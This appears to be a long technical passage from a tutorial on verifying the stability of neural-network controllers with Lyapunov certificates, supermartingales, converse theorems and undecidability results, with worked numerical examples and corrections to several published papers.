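To prove that the system stays close to the goal, the verifier must also compute c, the largest value of V(x+) over all states x in E. From a state in E, the next value of V is at most c, and from a state outside E, V falls. So after the first visit to E, V stays at or below c from the next step on, provided the sublevel set where V is at most c lies inside the certified one. In the example, the farthest successor of a state in E is 1/30 from the goal, so the state eventually stays within 0.034 of it.

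Control theorists call such a distance an ultimate bound, and the property of having one ultimate boundedness. Proving this property is the usual way to establish practical stability, in which trajectories reach a small neighbourhood of the goal and remain there. The proof does not depend on how the system behaves inside the neighbourhood, so the system may rest beside the goal, follow a periodic orbit or move chaotically.

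The bound can be tight. For example, the loop x+ = 0.5x + 0.02 comes to rest at 0.04, and V(x) = x² falls everywhere outside the interval from −0.05 to 0.05. From any state in that interval, the next state is at most 0.045 from the goal at 0. The final state is therefore provably within 0.045 of the goal, close to the true offset of 0.04.

The bound on the arrival time is much looser. From x = 1, the state comes within 0.05 of the goal in 7 steps, but the smallest drop in V outside the interval is 0.000475, which gives a limit of about 2,100 steps. A verifier can get a tighter bound from the ratio V(x+)/V(x), which is at most 0.81 outside the interval, so V needs at most 29 steps to fall from 1 to 0.0025.

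With several state variables, the ultimate bound can be much larger than the excluded ball. Suppose V(x) = x₁² + 100x₂² and E is a ball of radius 0.01. The state (0, 0.01), on the edge of the ball, has V = 0.01. So does (0.1, 0), which is ten times as far from the goal. A trajectory that leaves the ball can therefore move almost that far out while V falls. An engineer should report the size of the final sublevel set rather than the radius of the ball.

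The extra check fails if a state in E has a successor outside the certified set. The certificate then proves only that each trajectory visits E at least once.

### Two reasons for excluding a ball

Researchers exclude a neighbourhood of the goal for two reasons. Long and colleagues do so because trained policies often settle near the goal, and they use a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the pole on a cart. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues say that several other methods, including Chang and colleagues' 2019 method, exclude a neighbourhood because of numerical error. Others assume in advance that some neighbourhood of the goal is stable.

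A verifier can return the same result whether or not the closed loop converges to the goal. With V(x) = x² and an excluded radius of 0.05, it confirms the decrease for x+ = 0.5x, which converges to the goal, and also for x+ = 0.5x + 0.02, which does not. If the engineer shrinks the radius to 0.03, the second loop has a genuine counterexample at x = 0.035, because the next state is 0.0375. The first loop has no counterexample at any radius.

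A quicker test is to compute the state that follows the goal under the policy. If that state is not the goal, the policy has an offset, and a larger computation will not remove the ball around the goal. If the goal is a fixed point, the eigenvalues of the linearized system there usually show whether it is stable.

When the goal is stable and only the verifier is imprecise, a separate local proof can cover the excluded ball around the goal, as in the method of Chen and colleagues. The outer certificate then only has to prove that every trajectory enters the set where the local proof holds, and need not prove that trajectories stay there. When the policy hovers near the goal without converging to it, no local certificate exists at the goal, and practical stability is the most anyone can prove about that point.

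### Small regions where V may rise

A search can also end with a V that falls almost everywhere but rises in a few small regions away from the goal. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, prove that such a function can still be useful. Their theorem is for continuous time, where dV/dt is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. It concerns the states between two levels, c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, which form a ring around the goal. Let Ω be the part of this ring where V does not fall fast enough. The conditions are as follows:

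- outside Ω, dV/dt is below −aV for some constant a > 0;
- nowhere in the ring does dV/dt reach a·c₁;
- the system never stands still in the ring;
- each connected piece of Ω has a volume of at most ε, where ε is below a threshold that depends on the system and V.

Then trajectories that start slightly inside the outer level never cross it. After some time T, V stays below c₁ plus a margin that shrinks to zero with ε. The theorem also states that trajectories remain in the ring, but this cannot be meant literally, because in the paper's own example they cross the inner level and converge to the goal.

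The proof relies on the space a trajectory sweeps out. If V rises at a state, then by continuity it does not fall fast enough anywhere in a small ball around that state. A trajectory along which V keeps rising is therefore surrounded by a tube of some minimum width, and the whole tube must fit inside a piece of Ω. The tube keeps getting longer because the system never stands still. A piece with a small volume has no room for a long tube, so the trajectory soon leaves it, and V then falls by more than it rose.

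The system in the example spirals towards the origin in the plane, except in a disc of radius 0.01 centred 0.8 away from it. In the middle of this disc, the distance from the origin grows. Liu and colleagues set V equal to the squared distance and apply the theorem to the ring between distances 0.7 and 1. By the paper's definition, the area threshold is the smaller of 0.000386 and 0.000395, although the paper prints the larger. The disc's area is 0.000314, which is below both. Several such discs would also be allowed, because the threshold applies to each one separately.

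Liu and colleagues call their threshold rather conservative. It also shrinks quickly as the number of state variables grows, because it is proportional to the tube's cross-section. The tube in the example has a radius of about 0.002, and with six state variables, a tube of the same radius would have a cross-section of about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

Random sampling can put an upper bound on the total volume of violating states, which was one of the motivations for the theorem. Long and colleagues tested 10,000 pendulum samples, which could still miss violations in about 0.03 per cent of the region, an area of 0.03. If the pendulum had the same threshold as the spiral, an engineer would have to test about 780,000 states without finding a violation to bring the bound down to that threshold at 95 per cent confidence. They would also have to calculate the pendulum's actual threshold, which requires bounds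 on how steeply f, the policy and V change.

The condition that the system never stands still matters for trained policies. If a policy has a second resting point in the ring, a system that starts there never leaves, so V cannot fall at that point, however small the region of violation is. An offset from the goal is acceptable only if the resting point lies inside the inner level, where the theorem does not require V to fall.

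Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, restate the theorem and use it to assess policies that they train together with V. Their version leaves out the condition on standing still and reverses a set difference. The original requires a fast decrease on B∖Ω, the states in the ring B but not in Ω. Their version requires it on Ω∖B, which is empty because Ω is part of B, so the requirement has no effect.

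Taken literally, the restated version would certify unstable systems. One example is dx/dt = x with V(x) = x², in the ring where V lies between 1 and 4. The rate of change of V there is at most 8, so with a = 9 and an empty Ω, every printed condition holds, yet the state moves away from zero. The rest of Chang and Gao's text correctly describes Ω as the set of violations, so the reversal is probably a misprint. The missing condition is more serious, because an engineer who follows their version would not look for other resting points.

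A digital controller needs a separate theorem because a state that jumps from one step to the next doesn't sweep out a tube. Suppose a closed loop follows x+ = 0.5x except within 0.001 of 0.5 and −0.5, where it bends steeply so that 0.5 moves to −1 and −0.5 moves to 1. Zero, the goal, is the only fixed point, and V(x) = x² fails to decrease only there and on two intervals, each about 0.0008 long. But the state can cycle through 1, 0.5, −1 and −0.5 forever. A discrete-time theorem would have to allow a smaller volume of such violations for a steeper closed loop.

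### Decrease over several steps

Another relaxation lets V rise for a few steps as long as a weighted average of its later values is lower than its present value. Long and colleagues define a generalized Lyapunov function by the condition

(1/M) [σ₁(x)V(x₁) + … + σ_M(x)V(x_M)] < V(x)

at every state except the goal. Here x₁, …, x_M are the next M states, and the weights σᵢ are non-negative with an average of at least 1. V must also be continuous, zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. With M = 1, this is the ordinary condition.

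The condition comes from *Flexible-step Model Predictive Control based on Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard, 2022), which builds on non-monotonic Lyapunov functions. These combine the changes in V over one and two steps. In the paper's method, a controller plans several actions that satisfy the averaged condition, then applies them until V has fallen. A fixed policy cannot choose its actions this way, so its trajectories may not satisfy the condition. *Flexible-step MPC for Switched Linear Systems with No Quadratic Common Lyapunov Function* (Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard, 2024) applies the method to systems that switch between several linear modes and have no single quadratic Lyapunov function for all of them.

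The relaxation helps with the earlier two-piece ReLU loop x+ = −2 ReLU(x) + 0.4 ReLU(−x), which converges even though V(x) = x² quadruples in one step from any positive state. The table uses two steps with weights σ₁ = 0.2 and σ₂ = 1.8.

| Starting state | V at the start | V after one step | V after two steps | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.976 |
| x = −1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.592 |

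Both averages are below 1, and the loop behaves the same way at every scale, so V satisfies the condition everywhere. With σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, the average from x = 1 would be 2.32 and the condition would fail. If the weights add up to 2, σ₁ has to be below about 0.214 for the condition to hold.

### Why the multi-step condition proves convergence

If the weighted average is below V(x), at least one of the next M values of V is also below V(x). The trajectory therefore contains a sequence of states, at most M steps apart, along which V keeps falling. By the usual argument, V approaches zero along this sequence. Because the closed loop is continuous, the states in between also converge to the goal.

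To prove that the goal is also stable, Long and colleagues state that the distance from the goal shrinks along this sequence. That does not follow, because V can fall while the distance grows, as with x₁² + 100x₂² above. The theorem can be repaired. If the loop is continuous, a state that starts close enough to the goal stays near it for M steps. If the state starts closer still, V is low enough at the later states of the sequence to keep them inside a given small ball. Fürnsinn and colleagues prove asymptotic stability only for positive weights, whereas this argument also allows zero weights.

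For constant weights, an even shorter proof turns the multi-step function into an ordinary Lyapunov function. Take two steps with σ₁ + σ₂ = 2, and define

W(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(x₁).

The change in W over one step is

W(x₁) − W(x) = V(x₁) + (σ₂/2)V(x₂) − V(x) − (σ₂/2)V(x₁)
= (σ₁/2)V(x₁) + (σ₂/2)V(x₂) − V(x),

because 1 − σ₂/2 = σ₁/2. The last line is negative exactly when the two-step condition holds. In the ReLU example, W is 4.6x² for positive x and 1.144x² for negative x. From x = 1 it falls from 4.6 to 4.576, and from x = −1 it falls from 1.144 to 0.736.

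The same works for M steps. If the weights add up to M, the function

W(x) = V(x) + c₁V(x₁) + … + c_{M−1}V(x_{M−1}), with cᵢ = (σᵢ₊₁ + … + σ_M)/M,

decreases at every step. If the weights add up to more than M, scaling them down preserves the condition. A constant-weight certificate is therefore an ordinary Lyapunov function in a form that may be easier to find. Chen and colleagues' functions of the current and next states include the two-step case with a quadratic V.

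Long and colleagues give a different construction in their appendix, and it doesn't work as stated. They use

W(x) = V(x) + βV(x₁) + … + β^(M−1)V(x_{M−1})

with a small β. For M = 2, β has to be below half the smallest weight. Their formula for W at the next state is correct, but the inequality that they draw from it omits the positive term

(1/β − 1) [βV(x₁) + … + β^(M−1)V(x_{M−1})].

With the weights 0.2 and 1.8, their rule allows β = 0.05. In the ReLU example, W then rises from 1.2 at x = 1 to 4.032 at the next state, x = −2. This loop needs β above about 0.893, far outside the range they allow, and the formula with σ₂/2 gives 0.9. The error does not affect their main stability theorem, which has a separate proof. They also say that finding an explicit formula for weights that may be zero is an open problem. The coefficients cᵢ solve it for constant weights but not for weights that vary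 with the state.

### The limits of averaging

Averaging allows V to rise temporarily, but the system must still converge to the goal. If the system rests at 0.04, V stays constant, so a weighted average of its later values can't be lower than its present value when the weights average at least 1. Periodic orbits also violate the condition, as explained earlier, so no choice of horizon or weights lets it certify a policy that settles at an offset or into a cycle. If Long and colleagues' condition held everywhere outside their excluded ball, it would prove only that the system reaches the ball.

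A trajectory that starts in a sublevel set of V is also no longer guaranteed to stay there. In the ReLU example, the set where V is at most 1 runs from −1 to 1, but a trajectory from 1 goes to −2 before it returns. The verifier therefore has to confirm that all M next states stay in the checked region, and the engineer has to decide whether the excursion is safe. A positive weight σᵢ limits the excursion at step i, since V(xᵢ) must be below MV(x)/σᵢ. The sublevel sets of W don't have this problem. The one that reaches up to x = 1 extends down to about −2.005, so it includes the excursion.

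Long and colleagues also averaged over two steps, with weights of 1.54 and 0.46, to lower the matrix test's bound on the discount factor γ for x+ = 2x + u from 0.8090 to 0.6229. They report that more steps bring the bound closer to the true threshold of 1/3. The optimal loop multiplies the state by the same number at each step, so a quadratic V falls on average over two steps only if it falls at every step. The improvement would therefore have to come from less conservative estimates inside the test, not from the shape of V.

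The printed test cannot support these figures, however. Because of the sign on its free matrix S₂, increasing S₂ makes the inequalities easier to satisfy and also lowers the bound. In the scalar example, with the test's scaling constant set to 1, the values σ₁ = 0.2, σ₂ = 1.8, S₀ = 0.1, S₁ = 0.5 and S₂ = 100 satisfy every inequality. The theorem would then certify stability for all γ above 0.09, but at γ = 0.2 the optimal policy multiplies the state by 1.38 per step, so the loop is unstable. The loop is stable for all γ above 1/3, which includes the range above 0.6229, but the printed theorem does not prove stability there.

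### Guarantees for noisy systems

A gust of wind or a noisy actuator can push a system away from the goal at any time, so V may not fall at every step. Lechner and colleagues use ranking supermartingales, which were first developed to prove that programs with random choices terminate. For a chosen target set, a ranking supermartingale is a continuous, non-negative function V that falls in expectation outside the target. Specifically, there is some ε > 0 such that, from every state x outside the target, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε. V need not be zero in the target.

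If the target is a region the system cannot leave, such a function proves that the system reaches it with probability 1 and stays there. The expected arrival time is at most V(x)/ε, and the probability of needing t steps or more is at most V(x)/(εt). Lechner and colleagues also prove a bound that shrinks exponentially with t if the system can move only a limited distance per step.

A certificate can prove that a system reaches a region around the goal and stays there, even if noise keeps it from settling at the goal itself. For example, suppose the loop is x+ = 0.5x + w, where w is uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is the interval from −0.25 to 0.25. From inside the target, the next state is at most 0.225 from zero, so the system can't leave. Outside it, the expected value of V(x) = |x| falls by half of |x| each step, which is at least 0.125. Starting from x = 1, the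 expected arrival time is therefore at most 1/0.125 = 8 steps.

Many systems can leave their target after reaching it. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pendulum that small disturbances can tip out of the upright position. For such systems, an ordinary ranking supermartingale allows the system to enter and leave the target forever. The paper therefore also requires V to decrease in expectation in the part of the target where V is at least some level m. Outside the target, V must be at least m + LΔ + δ, where Δ is the longest possible step, L limits how steeply V changes, and δ > 0 is an additional margin.

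According to their theorem, the system then eventually stays in the target with probability 1. The argument is that a system in the inner set, where V is at most m, leaves the target with a probability of at most

p = (m + LΔ)/(m + LΔ + δ).

The probability of leaving N times would then be at most p^N, which tends to zero.

A simple random walk contradicts the theorem as stated. The state lies between 0 and 10 and moves up by 1 with probability 0.3 or down by 1 with probability 0.7, except that a move that would leave the range stops at its end. Let V(x) = x, m = 1 and δ = 1, and let the target be all states below 3. The expected decrease in V is at least 0.4 wherever V is at least 1, and V is at least 3 outside the target, so every condition holds. From any state, four upward moves in a row have probability 0.0081 and take the state to 4 or higher, so with probability 1 the state is outside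 the target infinitely often.

The number p limits the chance of leaving the target during a single excursion from the inner set. The state can return to the inner set and start another excursion any number of times, so the chance of eventually leaving the target can be 1. The conditions prove that the system always returns to the inner set, which is a form of recurrence, like the result of Moldenhauer and colleagues for discounted control. To prove that the system stays in the target, an engineer can show that no possible disturbance takes it out, as in the example with limited noise.

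### Arriving without having to stay

For some tasks, arrival is enough. A robot may only have to reach a charging station without hitting a wall, or another controller may take over near the goal. A reach-while-avoid certificate covers such tasks. Without noise, it is a function V with a lower bound and a level ρ such that

- V is at most ρ at every starting state;
- V is above ρ at every unsafe state;
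- V falls by at least ε > 0 per step from every state outside the target where V is at most ρ.

V cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the system reaches the target in finitely many steps. Until then, V stays at or below ρ, so the system avoids the unsafe states. As before, the verifier must check that no step leaves the region where V is known to satisfy these conditions.

When the system is noisy, the certificate limits the probability of failure. Suppose V is non-negative, at most 1 at the start and at least 20 at every unsafe state. Suppose also that its expected value falls by at least ε per step until the system reaches the target or V reaches 20. A non-negative quantity whose expected value never rises has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The system therefore reaches the target safely with at least 95 per cent probability.

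These certificates don't restrict what happens after the system reaches the target. A policy that swings a pendulum through the upright position and lets it fall on the other side can have one, if the target includes the speed at which the pendulum passes through. A target that limits the speed is stricter, but the pendulum may still fall after reaching it. If the policy is fixed and no other controller takes over, proving that the pendulum stays up requires a separate certificate.

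The table lists what each guarantee permits and excludes, assuming that its conditions hold throughout the relevant region.

| Guarantee | Permitted behaviour | Excluded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| V falls outside a small set | Entering the set and leaving it again, without limit | Staying in the certified region without ever reaching the set |
| The same, with a bound on V one step after the set (practical stability) | An offset, a cycle or chaotic motion near the goal | Leaving the final sublevel set after reaching it |
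| Almost Lyapunov conditions, continuous time | Brief rises in V, and any motion inside the inner level | Resting or cycling well outside the inner level |
| Multi-step decrease at every state except the goal | Rises in V and temporary excursions on the way to the goal | Offsets and lasting oscillation |
| Ranking supermartingale with a target that the system cannot leave | Random rises in V, and constant motion inside the target | Never arriving, except with probability zero, or leaving after arrival |
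| Reach-while-avoid certificate, without noise | Leaving the target after arrival, even for an unsafe state | Never arriving, or entering an unsafe state before arrival |

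## Does a failed search mean that the controller is unstable?

If a search finds no certificate for a continuous closed loop, either the goal is not asymptotically stable or the search missed a Lyapunov function V, since every asymptotically stable goal of such a system has one. A search can miss V because it covers only one class of candidates, such as the quadratics, and that class may contain no certificate even though the controller works.

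### Stable loops have Lyapunov functions

Control theorists call a result that starts from stability and derives the existence of V a converse Lyapunov theorem. Jiang and Wang published one for discrete-time systems with disturbances in 2002. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, surveys the field and gives a discrete-time version. Applied to a continuous closed loop x+ = g(x) with an asymptotically stable goal, it guarantees a smooth function V on the whole region of attraction that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and satisfies

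V(g(x)) ≤ V(x)/e.

V therefore falls to at most 37 per cent of its previous value at each step. This does not mean that the state converges quickly, because rescaling can make a slowly falling V fall this fast.

A short construction gives a continuous V, without the smoothness. Let x₀ = x, x₁, x₂, … be the trajectory from x, and define

V(x) = the largest of the numbers (2 − 1/(k+1)) |x_k| for k = 0, 1, 2, …

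The weights are 1, 1.5, 1.67 and so on, rising towards 2. The weighted distances have a maximum because the distances |x_k| shrink to zero. One step later, every remaining state has moved one place forward in the list and has a smaller weight, so V falls. Stability keeps V small near the goal. Around any other state in the region of attraction, only finitely many steps can supply the maximum, so V is continuous there because the loop is continuous.

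For the two-piece loop x+ = −2 ReLU(x) + 0.4 ReLU(−x), a trajectory starting at x = 1 has distances 1, 2, 0.8, 1.6 and so on from the origin, and the largest weighted distance is 1.5 × 2 = 3. For a trajectory starting at x = −1, the largest is 1.67 × 0.8 = 1.33. The construction therefore gives V = 3x for positive x and 1.33|x| for negative x. In one step, V falls from 3 to 2.67 when the loop starts at x = 1, and from 1.33 to 1.2 when it starts at x = −1.

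The formula is not a practical way to certify a policy, because it uses the entire trajectory from every state and assumes that every trajectory converges. Kellett compares converse theorems to Shannon's limit in communication theory, which establishes what a code can achieve but not how to construct one.

### What changes when the policy jumps

A policy that switches between preset actions usually makes the closed loop discontinuous, and V can then decrease at every step without the state converging to the equilibrium. For example, suppose that x+ = 0 for x between 0 and 1, and x+ = 1 + (x − 1)/2 for x above 1. V(x) = x falls at every step, but a state that starts at 2 moves to 1.5, then 1.25, and approaches 1 instead of 0.

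The remedy is to require V to fall by a minimum amount at each distance from the goal. In *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, Grüne and Kellett (2014) prove an equivalence for systems with disturbances that does not require the dynamics or V to be continuous. For systems without disturbances, their result implies that the state converges at a uniform rate exactly when some V, bounded above and below by increasing functions of |x|, falls by at least α(|x|) per step, where α is increasing and zero only at zero.

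Sometimes a stable loop's Lyapunov function has to be discontinuous. One example is the loop in which every state within 1 of the goal at 0 moves to 0, every state above 1 moves to 1, and every state below −1 moves to −1. All trajectories reach the goal within two steps. For x just above 1, the decrease condition is V(1) ≤ V(x) − α(|x|). If V were continuous, letting x approach 1 would give V(1) ≤ V(1) − α(1), which is impossible because α(1) is positive. The function that equals |x| up to distance 1 and |x| + 1 beyond it satisfies the condition, since it falls by exactly |x| at each step.

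This loop's stability is fragile. If a disturbance adds 0.001 at every step, a state above 1 lands on 1.001 each time and never reaches the goal. In *On robustness of stability and Lyapunov functions for discontinuous difference equations*, Kellett and Teel (2002) allow several possible successors at a state and prove that a smooth V exists exactly when the goal is asymptotically stable for every resulting trajectory. At x = 1, this loop would have both 0 and 1 as successors, so one trajectory could stay at 1 forever, and no smooth V exists. For a switching policy, a failed search among continuous functions may therefore mean that the loop is stable but a tiny disturbance would make it unstable.

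### Stable loops with no certificate in the class

Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published the best-known example of a class that is too poor in 2011. In continuous time, their system is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂.

The Lyapunov function V = log(1 + x₁²) + x₂² proves that every trajectory converges to zero, but no polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for the whole plane. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows that no ratio of polynomials is one either.

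The proof in *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) compares the values of a polynomial candidate V at two states on the same trajectory. The trajectory starts at (k, k) and reaches (e^(k−1), 1) at time log k. From (10, 10), for example, x₁ grows to about 8,100 before it shrinks. As k increases, V grows at most like a power of k at the starting state, but exponentially at the later state if it depends on x₁ there. (If it does not, a start at (k, αk) with a different α gives the contradiction.) For large k, V is therefore higher at the later state, but a Lyapunov function must decrease along the trajectory. The logarithmic Lyapunov function grows slowly enough with x₁ to avoid this, and falls from 104.6 to 19.0 between these states when k = 10.

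The obstacle is the system's behaviour far from the goal, which matters little when certifying a bounded region. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) points out that the same system has a quadratic Lyapunov function near zero. The function V = x₁² + cx₂² certifies an ellipse that extends to about 2.59 in x₂, and a large enough c makes the ellipse as wide as desired in x₁.

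Other systems have no polynomial certificate even near the goal. The 2018 paper constructs such a system in the plane with polynomials of degree seven, and *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives one of degree three. In both systems, convergence near the goal must be slower than exponential, since otherwise a quadratic certificate would exist there.

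A system controlled by a ReLU policy can have no polynomial Lyapunov function even when it converges exponentially. Near zero, any polynomial V(x) in one variable behaves like its lowest-degree term. V must be positive on both sides of zero, so that term must be ax^(2m) with a > 0. In the two-piece loop, a positive state x moves to −2x, which multiplies the term by 4^m, so V increases however small the region. A search over polynomials would therefore fail at every degree, even though the controller brings every state to the goal.

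Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves that a polynomial V does exist on any closed, bounded set under the stronger assumption that some twice-differentiable function W is at least |x|² and falls by at least |x|² per step. Korda could not establish whether exponential stability alone guarantees such a W. The two-piece loop shows that it does not, because a twice-differentiable W would behave like a constant plus ax² near the goal, and ax² quadruples there.

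Korda's own search avoids the problem by using a richer class of functions, in which V can depend on the outputs of the neurons as well as on the state. This class includes 25 ReLU(x)² + 5 ReLU(−x)², which certifies the two-piece loop and falls from 25 to 20 when the state moves from 1 to −2. More generally, when a bias-free ReLU policy controls a linear system, the closed loop is linear in each of several cones that meet at the goal. *An Alternative Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Discrete-Time Systems* proves that if such a loop converges exponentially from every state, some V with the same kind of structure is a certificate. A ReLU network can represent a continuous V of this kind, but it may need many neurons.

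Excluding a small ball around the goal also makes polynomial Lyapunov functions sufficient. On a closed, bounded part of the region of attraction outside the ball, the V from the converse theorem falls by at least some d > 0 at each step. A polynomial that stays within d/3 of V on this set and its successors falls by at least d/3, and a close enough one is also positive there. Such polynomials exist because polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set as closely as needed, but their degree may be far too high for a solver to handle.

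### What undecidability means for one controller

Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (2001) that no algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly decide for every system of the form x+ = sat(Ax) whether all trajectories converge to a stable goal. Here A is a matrix of rational numbers, and sat clips each variable to the range from −1 to 1.

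The proof turns computer programs into control systems. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Blondel and colleagues store the tape in the digits of the state variables. With two symbols, the tape 1, 0, 1 can be stored as 2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64 = 0.53125. A number between 0.5 and 0.75 starts with the symbol 1, and one between 0 and 0.25 starts with 0. Moving along the tape removes the leading digit. Here, the affine operation 4x − 2 does this and gives 0.125. The gaps between the intervals leave room to join these operations into one continuous function.

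Another variable stays at 1 while the machine runs. When the machine halts, this variable drops to zero and causes the rest of the state to do the same. The system therefore converges from every state exactly when the machine halts from every starting configuration. The logician Hooper had already proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine does so.

Korda transferred the result to neural controllers by writing the clipping function as two ReLU neurons. No algorithm can therefore decide stability for every linear system with a ReLU policy. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, points out that the problem remains undecidable even on a bounded region, the box from −1 to 1, because every trajectory of the clipped system enters that box after one step. For continuous piecewise-affine loops in general, Blondel and colleagues report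 that an algorithm for deciding stability exists for one state variable but not for three, and they left the case of two open.

Stability is also undecidable for smooth equations. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proves this for stability that doesn't require convergence in continuous-time polynomial systems, and credits the results to two AI systems, ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) covers stability with convergence.

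A given policy may still be easy to certify, because undecidability only rules out a method that works for every member of an infinite family. Blondel and colleagues describe a procedure, which they credit to Eduardo Sontag, that succeeds for every stable system of the form x+ = sat(Ax). It checks that the eigenvalues of A have absolute value below 1, then computes the set of states reachable from the box after one step, two steps and so on. Once this set lies strictly inside the box, no variable reaches its limit again, so the loop is linear from then on and converges.

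One example is the earlier loop x₁+ = 0.5x₁ + x₂, x₂+ = 0.5x₂, with both variables clipped. Both eigenvalues are 0.5. The table gives the largest value of each variable over all starting states in the box.

| Steps | Largest \|x₁\| | Largest \|x₂\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

After three steps, every trajectory is strictly inside the box. This proves convergence without a Lyapunov function.

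If the system is unstable, the procedure never ends. A second procedure solves linear equations to look for periodic orbits of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it ends if the system has an orbit other than the goal. If every unstable system had such an orbit, running both procedures at once would always decide stability. No procedure can do that, so Blondel and colleagues deduce that some unstable systems have no such orbit.

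Undecidability also means that there is no general way to compute, from a policy's weights, how large a semidefinite program the search might need. If there were, solving programs up to that size would decide stability. A failure at degree 10 or 20 therefore does not establish that degree 30 would fail too.

In practice, the worst case may be rare. Korda tested randomly generated linear systems with ReLU networks, with up to 50 state variables, several hundred neurons or 30 layers, though not all at once. The search used a V that was quadratic in the state and neuron outputs. It certified every stable instance and failed for every unstable one, up to the solver's rounding error. Korda notes that the theory does not explain this success. The networks had random weights and no biases, so the result is weak evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

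### Testing the goal before searching further

After a failed search, a few quick tests can often identify the cause. The first checks whether the loop maps the goal to itself. If it does not, the policy has an offset, and the engineer should solve for the nearby fixed point. In a piecewise-affine loop, a fixed point computed from one piece's formula counts only if it lies in that piece. With a smooth policy or model, Newton's method gives a numerical solution.

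Consider the system x+ = x + u with a policy that becomes steeper away from the goal, so that the closed loop is

x+ = −0.5x within 1 of the goal, and x+ = −3x + 2.5 for x above 1,

with the mirror image for x below −1. The outer formula gives the solution x = 0.625, but this is not above 1, so it is not a fixed point of the loop. The only fixed point is the goal.

The next step is to compute the eigenvalues at the goal. Here the only eigenvalue is −0.5, so the goal is asymptotically stable, and some quadratic must certify a small enough region around it. If a search over quadratics fails even on a tiny region, the cause is numerical error or a mistake in the program. If the eigenvalues instead show that the goal is unstable, the search can stop.

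When the eigenvalue test is inconclusive or does not apply, as when several pieces meet at the goal, the engineer can try to prove instability with a condition from Bof and colleagues. Suppose that V is continuous, zero at the goal and positive at some states arbitrarily close to it. If V increases in one step from every state near the goal where it is positive, the goal is unstable, because a trajectory that starts at such a state cannot stay nearby. For the system x+ = 1.2x + u with u = −20x³, V(x) = x² increases from every nonzero state with |x| < 0.1. The verifier that checks whether a function decreases can also check this condition.

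### Finding and confirming a cycle

If the goal passes these tests, long simulations from all parts of the region can reveal cycles and escapes. The length of the simulations should depend on the slowest eigenvalue. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, the distance from the goal takes about 690 steps to shrink a thousandfold. After a 200-step episode, 13 per cent of the initial distance remains, which can look like an offset.

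Rounding can also produce false cycles. If a program rounds every state to two decimals, the loop x+ = 0.99x stays at 0.30 forever, because 0.297 rounds back to 0.30. An apparent cycle therefore needs an exact check. In a piecewise-affine loop, the engineer notes which piece each state of the suspected cycle lies in and composes the formulas of those pieces into one affine map x → Mx + c. Solving x = Mx + c in exact arithmetic gives the candidate orbit. The orbit is real if every state on it lies in the piece noted for it.

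Take the system x+ = x + 0.05u with u = −30x, clipped to values between −1 and 1, and let the policy receive the position one step late. A simulation that starts close to zero settles into a pattern of six positions, approximately

0.05, 0.05, 0, −0.05, −0.05, 0.

The state consists of the current position x and the previous position p. Following the formulas of the six pieces, starting where both positions are about 0.05, gives

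x → 0.25x + 0.0375,  p → −0.5x + 0.075.

The exact solution is x = 0.05 and p = 0.05. The calculation assumed that the policy reaches its limit when the delayed position is 0.05 or −0.05, but not when it is 0. This assumption holds because the policy reaches its limit when the delayed position is at least 1/30 from zero. This proves that the loop has the cycle, and the factor of 0.25 shows that nearby trajectories approach it.

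The converse theorems also apply to such a cycle. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) cites a discrete-time version for closed sets instead of single points. For the delayed loop, there is a continuous function that is zero on the six states of the orbit and decreases with each step from every other state that the orbit attracts. This function proves that the system settles into the cycle, which may be close enough to the goal for some purposes.

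Simulations reveal attracting cycles but usually miss repelling ones. In the loop with the steep outer pieces, solving the equations for a two-step cycle gives x = 9x − 10, so the state alternates between 1.25 and −1.25. Any deviation from this cycle triples at each step. A simulation that starts at 1.2499999 converges to the goal, and one that starts at 1.2500001 escapes. Neither shows the cycle, although its two points are the edges of the region of attraction.

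### Following a counterexample forward

A counterexample rules out one candidate Lyapunov function but doesn't show that the controller is unstable. To find out whether the controller also fails at that state, the engineer simulates the loop from there. In the two-piece loop, V(x) = x² fails at x = 1, but the trajectory from that state still converges to zero.

In the loop with the steep outer pieces, the same V on the box from −2 to 2 has a counterexample at x = 1.5. The trajectory from there goes to −2, 3.5 and −8 and keeps growing in magnitude. This is evidence against the controller at that state, and no other V can certify a set that contains it. The policy can still be certified on a smaller set. V(x) = x² falls at every state within 1.25 of the goal except the goal itself, so it certifies the entire region of attraction.

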